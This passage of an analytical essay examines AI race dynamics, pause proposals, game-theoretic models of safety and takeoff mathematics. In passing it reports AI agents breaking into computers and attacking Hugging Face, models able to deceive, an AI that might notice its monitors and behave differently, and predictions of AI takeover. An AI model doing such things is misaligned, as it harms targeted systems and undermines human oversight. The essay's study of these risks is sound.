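A pause by one company still makes that company's systems safer. The flaws that OpenAI's agents found would have existed whatever Google was doing. If the main danger is an accident inside one laboratory, Zuckerberg has a point, and each company can stop when it needs to, provided it notices in time and is honest about what it finds. But separate pauses won't be enough if the danger is that capabilities everywhere are growing faster than anyone's ability to understand them.

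A whole field has paused before. In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, they complied until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February. The pause shows that competing researchers can stop together for about seven months, but most of these researchers worked in universities on public grants, and none had borrowed billions to build a laboratory. AI companies would have to stop with far more money at stake, and some of them operate under governments that distrust each other.

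Verification might be the easiest part to arrange, but it is already proving awkward. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports having evaluators inside the companies, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he complains that they are not getting the full access of an employee, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Without that access, it would be hard to tell from outside whether a company had kept its promise.

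### What Amodei changed his mind about

In 2025 Amodei compared AI to a bus that nobody could stop but that he wanted to steer. In January 2026 he described humanity as entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay quoted by Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By November 2026 he also wanted to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), though in the same paragraph he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

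He did change his mind about slowing down, but less than the two metaphors suggest. The 2025 essay already said that if democracies had a clear lead, they might "spend" part of it on understanding their models before building more powerful ones. Without a lead, he expected geopolitics to make any slowdown "essentially impossible". So he already thought a slowdown was possible given a clear lead when he wrote that nobody could stop the bus, and his plan still includes that condition.

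He now thinks a slowdown would achieve more. He says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time, and he compares studying the safety of that period's models to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises and what prevents it. He also thinks the matter is urgent because AI now speeds up the work of building AI and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. None of these points bears on whether a slowdown is possible, and all of them could be true even if the bus had always had working brakes.

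His new position is somewhat at odds with his old one. If the forces behind AI were too powerful to stop, a law that made every developer wait 90 days would be hopeless too. If Congress can impose 90 days, it could presumably impose a year, though a longer wait would probably meet more opposition because companies would lose more money and more of their lead over China. That opposition might prevent a longer wait, but it is a political limit, and people can argue about where it lies in a way they could not if progress were inexorable.

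Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, but his reasons don't separate the two claims. He believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. Only the first reason bears much on feasibility, and it would be much weaker if those states paused too. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and suspects that the answer is no. If so, Amodei would stay on the bus even if it could stop. Amodei does add that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

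## The race between companies and between countries

People who say that nobody can stop AI usually mean that if they stopped, somebody else would carry on. The race, probably the most common metaphor for AI development, expresses this idea. Unlike a train, a runner can stop at any moment, but he keeps going because the others do.

American politicians in both parties use the race metaphor. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and the plan compares the contest to the space race. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects other examples. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, said of military AI that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, it will fall behind everywhere.

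People who want to slow AI down also talk about a race. In September 2026 Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, said that with "a completely unfettered race" to build superintelligent robots, the chance of losing control in the next few decades would be far above 50% (CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). Unlike Hegseth, Tegmark doesn't expect the winner to be safe.

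### Five contests with one name

The space race was like a sprint for a prize. Sprinters' speed depends on how much they want the prize and how close their rivals are, and anyone who slows down loses it. A sprint also ends at a finish line, and President Kennedy chose the Moon as that line in 1961, partly because his advisers thought the United States could get there first. The Americans first landed in 1969 and stopped after five more landings.

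An arms race has no finish line. Before the First World War, Britain and Germany each built battleships at a pace that depended on what the other had just ordered, and either would have become weaker by slowing down alone. Germany largely gave up around 1912, when it wanted the money for its army. In 1922 five naval powers ended a later race by agreeing to scrap dozens of battleships and limit the rest, which was possible because battleships are easy to count.

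In a race to the bottom, the runners gain speed by dropping safety. *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical study of when developers will behave safely, describes a simple version in which developers need a fixed number of steps to finish. Those who follow safety procedures pay extra and take one step per round, while those who skip them take more than one. If the work needs 100 steps and the unsafe developer takes 1.25 per round, it finishes after 80 rounds and the careful one finishes 20 rounds later. A careful developer can't compete unless customers or the law punish the unsafe one.

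Faster AI development can reduce safety even if nobody skips a safety procedure. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers can use today's AI systems to study how to make AI safe. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) If developers replace each generation of systems twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with it, so they learn less before more capable systems arrive.

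Developers can also cut corners when they have no rival. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under time pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Ending the AI race would remove one reason to skip tests, but AI companies would still have deadlines.

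Anthropic hoped to start a race to the top, in which companies compete to have better safeguards. The pace then depends on what customers, employees and regulators expect, and a company that stops improving looks careless next to its rivals. Anthropic (2026) says the plan partly worked. It published its safety policy in September 2023, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such documents.

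Publishing a policy costs a company little, though, and so far companies have been able to afford the safeguards. Anthropic says it could add its current safeguards at a reasonable cost, but that it may be impossible for any company to build the strongest ones alone. A race to the top is likely to slow as safety gets more expensive, which is also when the race would matter most.

The last kind of race is towards a cliff, where the winner loses too. Katja Grace, who ran the AI Impacts surveys, described such a race in a 2023 article for Time, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. In a classic arms race, she wrote, one side could at least in theory get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and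 that he himself would sprint more carefully than Bob.

In the thin-ice metaphor, people in a crowd on a frozen lake are tempted to sprint because they fear that Bob, one of the others, will. Standing still doesn't protect them, since Bob can break the ice under everyone, but neither does sprinting. "Somebody else will do it" is therefore a much weaker excuse for sprinting on thin ice than in an ordinary race.

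### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the race to the bottom. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first.

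Each bit of safety a team adds therefore slows it by the same amount. μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is large, a skilled team can be safe and still win, but if μ is small, the most reckless team usually wins.

Only the winner's safety affects what happens next. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

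Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. This is less strange than it sounds, since a laboratory may know what resources it has without knowing how hard the problem is. All n teams then choose the same s. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

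s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its chance of success is one in four. If both teams took every precaution, it would be one in two. But neither can be fully careful on its own, because the other would gain by cutting its safety a little.

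If each team knows only its own capability x, weak teams take more risks to compensate, and the safety level becomes s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Call the gap between them Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to be less safe than the leader by Δ, which gives it a chance of success of s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It stops competing when these are equal, so the leader can afford a safety level of

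s = Δ/e.

A leader who is 0.2 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore runs an 80% risk of disaster to stay in front.

With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
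| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does knowing how far along the other teams are, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader who knows that another team is close behind.

More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If skill matters a lot (μ = 5), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

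Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should merge, share technology and build trust. Their result about information is harder to apply. In their model, it is dangerous for teams to know how far ahead their rivals are, which AI companies can learn from public test scores. But the model leaves out agreements between teams, and real companies that made one would need to know a lot about one another to check that everyone was keeping to it. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

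Nobody can measure μ or e for the AI industry, so the percentages aren't estimates of the real risk. The model also assumes that the race ends once somebody builds the first powerful AI, and that safety always slows development, which Hinton denies when he calls regulation a steering wheel.

### When restraint fails and when trust is enough

Whether two rivals can slow down depends heavily on how dangerous rushing is. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and the loser gets nothing. If both are careful or both rush, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins. A rushed project has a probability q of ending in a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

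If q is 20%, the average payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A rushes** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by rushing and only 5 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 4 by rushing and nothing by being careful. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both rush and get 4 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise. A fine of more than 4 for rushing would make being careful the better choice for both.

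Now let q be 60% and leave everything else the same:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A now does best by being careful too. A should rush only if it expects B to rush. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer together but lose it if one of them runs off after a hare. A will be careful without any threat of punishment if it thinks the probability that B will be careful is more than (1 − q)/q, or two-thirds in this case.

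The dilemma turns into a stag hunt when q passes 50%. The threshold is this high because the calculation treats a disaster as no worse than losing. If each developer's payoff from a disaster were −90 instead of 0, the switch would come at 5%. Whether AI companies face the dilemma therefore depends partly on how likely and how bad they think a disaster would be. Two people who disagree about that may reach different conclusions about the race even if both are reasoning correctly.

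At the cliff, where q is 100%, rushing gains nothing whatever the rival does. Somebody who rushes anyway doesn't believe in the cliff.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) makes a similar point without numbers. People are clearly racing to build AI, Grace writes, but that doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Chess champions who played chess at an event with prizes only for checkers would be using a bad strategy, and the event would not really be a chess tournament. She suggests picturing rival cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers.

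Companies use the race to justify imposing risks on other people. But a race that is a stag hunt for the public can be a prisoner's dilemma for a company. Grace wrote in 2023 that most of us may not care if Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a lot. So a company's managers might be right that they gain by rushing, and everyone else could still have good reason to stop them.

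### Battleships and electricity

Experts on war dislike the "arms race" version of the metaphor most. Heather Roff, whom Scharre quotes, wrote in 2019 that it "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Scharre adds that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon like a missile or a tank. Countries may well compete to adopt it, as they did with industrial machinery, and early adopters may become richer and stronger, but that doesn't make the competition an arms race.

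Scharre also applies a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who defined an arms race by how fast two rivals' military spending grows. Growth of 4 or 5% a year is normal, while in an arms race it exceeds 10% and may reach 25%. Bloomberg Government found that the American defence budget for 2020 included about $5 billion for AI research and development, or 0.7% of the total. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at about 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition".

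Wallace's threshold applies to military spending as a whole, but AI spending by itself has grown fast enough to pass it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year. However, a budget line for any new technology starts small and grows quickly. AI spending is also hard to measure. Bloomberg's estimate for 2020 is six times the Pentagon's request for 2021.

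The comparison with electricity has become weaker since Scharre wrote, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into computers even though nobody had designed them as weapons. Most of the money for such systems comes from private companies rather than defence budgets, so a test based on defence spending would miss it even if the systems turned out to be militarily decisive.

Scharre still thinks military competition can be harmful, but he thinks "security dilemma" describes it better. This is a situation in which a country makes itself safer in ways that make others less safe, they respond, and everyone may end up worse off. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second most senior official, asked what the United States should do if its opponents let machines make decisions and the machines made them faster, "even if they’re bad". If every army responds by automating too, battles might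 become too fast for anyone to control, even though no government wanted that.

Stock exchanges have had the same problem with automated trading, which can make prices collapse within minutes. Regulators introduced circuit breakers, which pause all trading when prices move too fast. Scharre notes that countries have no regulator above them and would have to agree on such measures themselves.

After a crash in a motor race, officials can send out a safety car, and every driver has to queue behind it without overtaking. The leader stays in front but loses his margin as the others close up, so he has the most reason to complain. A government could impose a similar slowdown on the AI companies in its own country.

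### Talking a race into being

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. The dangers are similar, such as skimping on safety or a greater risk of conflict, but talk can cause them before anyone is racing. A government that believes its rival is racing may speed up, which the rival then takes as proof that it has to hurry too. Arbel and Tokson make the same objection to race talk, as do the Cambridge University essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

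The payoff tables show when this objection is right. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference because both sides rush whatever they believe. In a stag hunt, each side rushes only if it expects the other to, so a speech that lowers A's trust in B from 70% to 60% would be enough to start a race when q is 60%. People who call the rhetoric dangerous are therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that trust could have prevented the race.

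In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American officials. But Transformer reports that the government's later AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It concentrates on getting industries to use AI, to help the economy and deal with an ageing population. In the *People's Daily*, China's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI.

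A government that was secretly racing might publish the same documents. Transformer's somewhat better evidence is that the Chinese government hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, but they spend far less on it than American companies do.

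Some Americans also had their own reasons to talk about a race. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead". Having a motive to make such claims does not make them false. Transformer discloses an interest of its own, since its main funder also paid for work that shaped American policy towards China.

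Race rhetoric may already have done some harm. When the White House published its AI plan, experts were meeting at an AI conference in Shanghai. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the way a stag hunt fails, when each side gives up on cooperating because it doubts the other will cooperate.

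In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI. The United States called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". They may need to agree on what the dialogue is about before either can reassure the other. Still, governments in a stag hunt can gain by talking, and few people who speak of winning the AI race have tried to show that it isn't a stag hunt.

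### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

The clearest evidence that the competition exists outside speeches comes from Anthropic, which had strong reasons to deny it.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

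The person on the ice reasons the same way when he thinks he would sprint more carefully than Bob. The argument may be correct, but every company can make it, and they can't all be the careful one. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Such a promise is useful only when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic was withdrawing it in case that happened.

Anthropic kept part of the promise. An appendix, still listed in the July 2026 version, commits it to following stricter industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A hunter in a stag hunt behaves this way. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep such a commitment, because it would gain most by rushing when it was sure the others were being careful. So either Anthropic believes that trust could be enough to keep companies careful,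 or the commitment is weaker than it looks.

Anthropic still delayed its next model by at least six weeks after withdrawing the promise. That is a large part of a typical lead. The research group Epoch AI found in 2026 that the lead had changed 17 times and that the median leader kept it for about seven weeks.

The gap between the leader and the runner-up is small, and everyone can see it. In the precipice model, these conditions are bad because the leader can take very few safety precautions without losing its lead. If the leader also thinks second place is worthless, it will take nearly any risk to stay ahead.

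But Epoch's figures also show that second place still has value. In the model, the race ends when someone wins, whereas real companies have lost the lead and kept selling their products. A company that loses the lead in March may regain it by May. Companies that fall behind lose customers and perhaps investors, but so far no leading company has lost the chance to catch up. Anthropic's fear of losing its influence would be more convincing if the pause lasted two years rather than two months.

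### What would the winner win?

Politicians rarely say what winning the AI race would mean, though the right policy depends on it. Officials under President Biden thought that the first country to build AGI might gain permanent dominance, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He favored selling chips to China because he thought it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on China's own.

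It isn't clear how to tell who is ahead. CEPA, a think tank, lists possible measures such as military systems in use, research spending, manufacturing and adoption by businesses, and notes that a careful choice among them can support any story. Spectators at a real race can see who is in front because there is only one course. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Transformer that Chinese developers are racing towards different goals from American ones, namely efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines. If so, both countries could succeed at what they are trying to do.

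A lead may also be hard to keep, because competitors can learn from the leader. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Competitors can also train a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

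In cycling, a rider close behind another uses much less energy because the one in front blocks the wind. In some track sprints, the riders almost stop as each tries to make the other lead. If AI development works like this, a leading country that speeds up or slows down makes its rival do the same. That gives the leader less reason to fear that others will get ahead if it slows down, though a rival that has almost caught up needs less help and might overtake anyway.

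Some leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that nobody has fully written down, whereas much of the knowledge behind an AI model is in papers and among researchers whom a rival can hire. This suggests that a country that wants a lasting lead should focus on chips and power stations, work that safety tests on AI models would hardly slow down.

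In military competition, they argue, a country could win for good only by permanently disabling the other, by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. They doubt that politicians mean this by winning, and they think any who do should say so openly.

The best argument for a lasting prize is that an AI system might become good enough to improve itself, so that a lead of a few weeks would grow instead of shrinking. Arbel and Tokson reply that the gains would have to grow exponentially for that to happen, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would probably slow the leader until the others caught up.

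## Explosions, chain reactions and takeoff

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

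Good called this machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". That is a strange thing to ask of the machine, because we could rely on its answer only if it were honest, just as a bank could rely on its accountant's advice about how to catch him stealing only if he were honest. Every redesign would also have to preserve the docility. If each new machine had a 99% chance of being as docile as the one that designed it, the chance of preserving docility through a hundred redesigns would be about 37%.

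An explosion is a very discouraging metaphor because nobody can steer it, it ends before anyone can react, and the only way to stop it is not to set it off. But Good was too confident when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines, because a process can reinforce itself without exploding.

### When improvements lead to improvements

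Suppose an AI system finds an improvement worth one unit. The improved system then finds another r units, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

If r is below 1, the process eventually dies out. The first unit grows to a total of 2 if r is 0.5, and to 10 if r is 0.9. If r is exactly 1, each round adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If r is above 1, each round adds more than the last.

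Blacksmiths have long used hammers to make better hammers, so a technology that helps to improve itself is nothing new. Two METR researchers point out in a note, METR (2026), that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research with no people involved. It is already happening in the first sense, but not in the last.

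The sum also leaves out time. If r is 1.1 and each round takes six months, the improvements need more than three and a half years to double in size, which is a very leisurely explosion. A common way to include time is the equation

dI/dt = cIᵃ,

where I is the capability of AI systems, c sets the pace, and a measures how strongly present capability speeds up further growth. When I doubles, the next doubling has twice as far to go, but growth is 2ᵃ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − a) times as long as the one before.

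With I starting at 1 and c equal to 1 per year, the equation gives these waiting times in years:

| | 2 times the start | 8 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0.83 | 3.7 | 61 | 1,998 |
| a = 1 | 0.69 | 2.1 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| a = 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

When a is below 1, growth continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When a is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. When a is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and I becomes infinite after 1/((a − 1)c) years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the idea of a "technological singularity" to Good's paper.

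Only the last case is an explosion in the strict sense. Even then, if a were 1.01, the explosion would be a century away. Nothing real can become infinite, either. The chain reaction in the Hiroshima bomb stopped when the bomb blew itself apart, after roughly 1 of its 64 kilograms of uranium had split. Any intelligence explosion would also run out of something, such as chips, electricity or ideas, and control depends on how far it gets first.

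In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore look for something more modest, a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even though the number of researchers and chips stays the same. This requires *a* to be above 1 for now, but *a* can fall later, in which case the acceleration is temporary.

### The pile under the stadium

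Nuclear physicists have worked with the same mathematics since the 1940s. When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, which may split other atoms, escape, or be absorbed without causing another split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, holds steady if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1.

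Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, under the stands of a Chicago stadium. They measured its neutrons as it grew. A pile with k below 1 multiplies the few neutrons always present by 1/(1 − k), the same formula as before, so Fermi could use the readings to work out how close k was to 1 and predict how many layers he would need.

On 2 December 1942 Fermi had a colleague pull out the last neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time. After each pull the clicking of the counters sped up and then levelled off, until the final pull, when it kept speeding up. The pile had reached a k of about 1.0006, and its power doubled roughly every two minutes, reaching about half a watt before Fermi ordered the rods back in.

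A neutron in such a pile takes about a thousandth of a second to cause the next splitting, so at that k the power should have doubled in little more than a second. It took two minutes because about 0.65% of the neutrons come from fragments of split atoms and appear seconds or even a minute later. As long as k stays below about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so they limit its speed. Above that, it can grow without them, far too fast for anyone to move a rod in time.

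This is why nuclear power is possible. Reactor operators keep k close to 1 and have seconds or minutes to correct a mistake, but the margin is small. In January 1961, a worker at the SL-1 reactor in Idaho was supposed to lift a control rod about 10 centimetres but lifted it about 50. The reactor, built for 3 megawatts, reached about 20,000 megawatts within milliseconds, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three men there.

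A chain reaction is a better metaphor for AI than an explosion because it separates whether the process sustains itself from how quickly each round follows the last. The slow steps in AI research are training runs that take months, experiments that take days, and data centres that take years to build. They slow AI progress somewhat as delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction in a reactor. If AI systems found ways to improve themselves that needed none of these steps, people could lose most of their time to react even if r rose only a little.

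Engineers can also design a reactor so that k falls as the fuel heats up, and the reactor partly corrects itself. The Chernobyl reactor did the opposite in some conditions, because steam bubbles in its cooling water raised k. AI research resembles the safer design if improvements get harder to find as researchers make more of them.

Shutting a reactor down doesn't end the danger at once. The reactors at Fukushima stopped automatically after the earthquake in 2011, but the fuel kept producing heat, and three of them melted down after the tsunami knocked out their cooling. Halting AI research would likewise leave the existing models in place. People living near a reactor also may not be consulted about it. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago project, didn't ask the university's president for permission because he thought the president would have to refuse.

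### What Yudkowsky takes from the pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky used Fermi's pile as an analogy in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might improve. He was struck that the team added ordinary bricks one by one, with little visible effect, until a tiny further change in k made the pile behave completely differently. Someone judging by the pile's past behavior would have predicted that one more layer would do very little. Fermi had worked out the physics beforehand, so he wasn't surprised.

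In his later paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats Good's explosion as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself. He calls this an open problem. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares return to reactors, mainly because the difference between a working reactor and an exploding one is so small.

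The example is good evidence that gradual changes can have abrupt results, but weaker evidence that those results would come as a surprise, because Fermi could see the change coming from his neutron counts. A pile with a reproduction factor of 0.9 multiplies its neutrons by 10, and one at 0.99 multiplies them by 100. If AI research is approaching a similar threshold, progress should already be speeding up noticeably.

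The comparison also overstates how well AI developers can predict and control their systems. Fermi could calculate k, but nobody has a theory for calculating r. Uranium can't detect or resist a control rod, whereas an AI system doing research on its successor might notice the people monitoring it and behave differently.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it a takeoff. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Since then people have used "fast" for longer periods, and many would use it for the takeoff that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected hundreds of millions of AI researchers to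 compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. China's economy didn't grow that fast even during its boom. Anyone who is reassured that Christiano expected a slow takeoff has probably misunderstood him.

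He argued that a slightly worse version of a useful thing usually comes first. Before anyone builds an AI that can transform the economy in one year, somebody will probably build one that can do it in four, and people will use it. A slow takeoff therefore brings big changes earlier than a fast one, in which life stays fairly normal until shortly before the more powerful AI arrives.

People who expect a fast takeoff often point to human evolution. Human brains are only about three or four times as big as those of chimpanzees and have much the same parts, but only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build rockets, so a small change could improve that ability a great deal. He argued that AI developers, who constantly select their systems for usefulness, would make most of the gains gradually.

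So far AI has mostly developed gradually, as Christiano, the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff, expected. Each model has been somewhat better than the last, and hundreds of millions of people use them. But that doesn't guarantee that progress will stay gradual. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape.

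### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and eight fellow economists tried to work out whether AI research has passed its threshold. They divided the loop into three links. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which then add to research effort. The strength of each link is its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the one before it grows by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives r, and if r is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

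They estimate the strength of the first link at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They estimate the second at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. They use the exponential of that score, so that one more point is roughly like one unit of growth. There is almost no direct evidence about the third link, but the product of all three exceeds 1 if the third is more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

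Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would be strong enough if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate how much models have contributed, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies couldn't yet show that AI made engineers faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that month, scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers have since said in a survey that AI makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain comes to only 9% per point. At that rate, r is a little under 0.6, so they conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though the loop was getting stronger.

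The conclusion depends heavily on figures that nobody knows well. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, but the paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold a year. Using the newer estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed. But if engineers had become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, and r would be below 1 with either estimate.

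The technology writer Ramez Naam reached a more sceptical result in September 2026. He estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times as strong as it is to sustain itself, which corresponds to an r between 0.1 and 0.2. He added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same.

Even a loop below the threshold can speed up progress a lot. In the economists' model, if r stays below 1 and everything else grows as before, models eventually improve 1/(1 − r) times as fast as they would without the loop. With Naam's figures, progress would be 11 to 25% faster. With an r of 0.5, it would be twice as fast, so AI could double its own rate of improvement without an explosion following.

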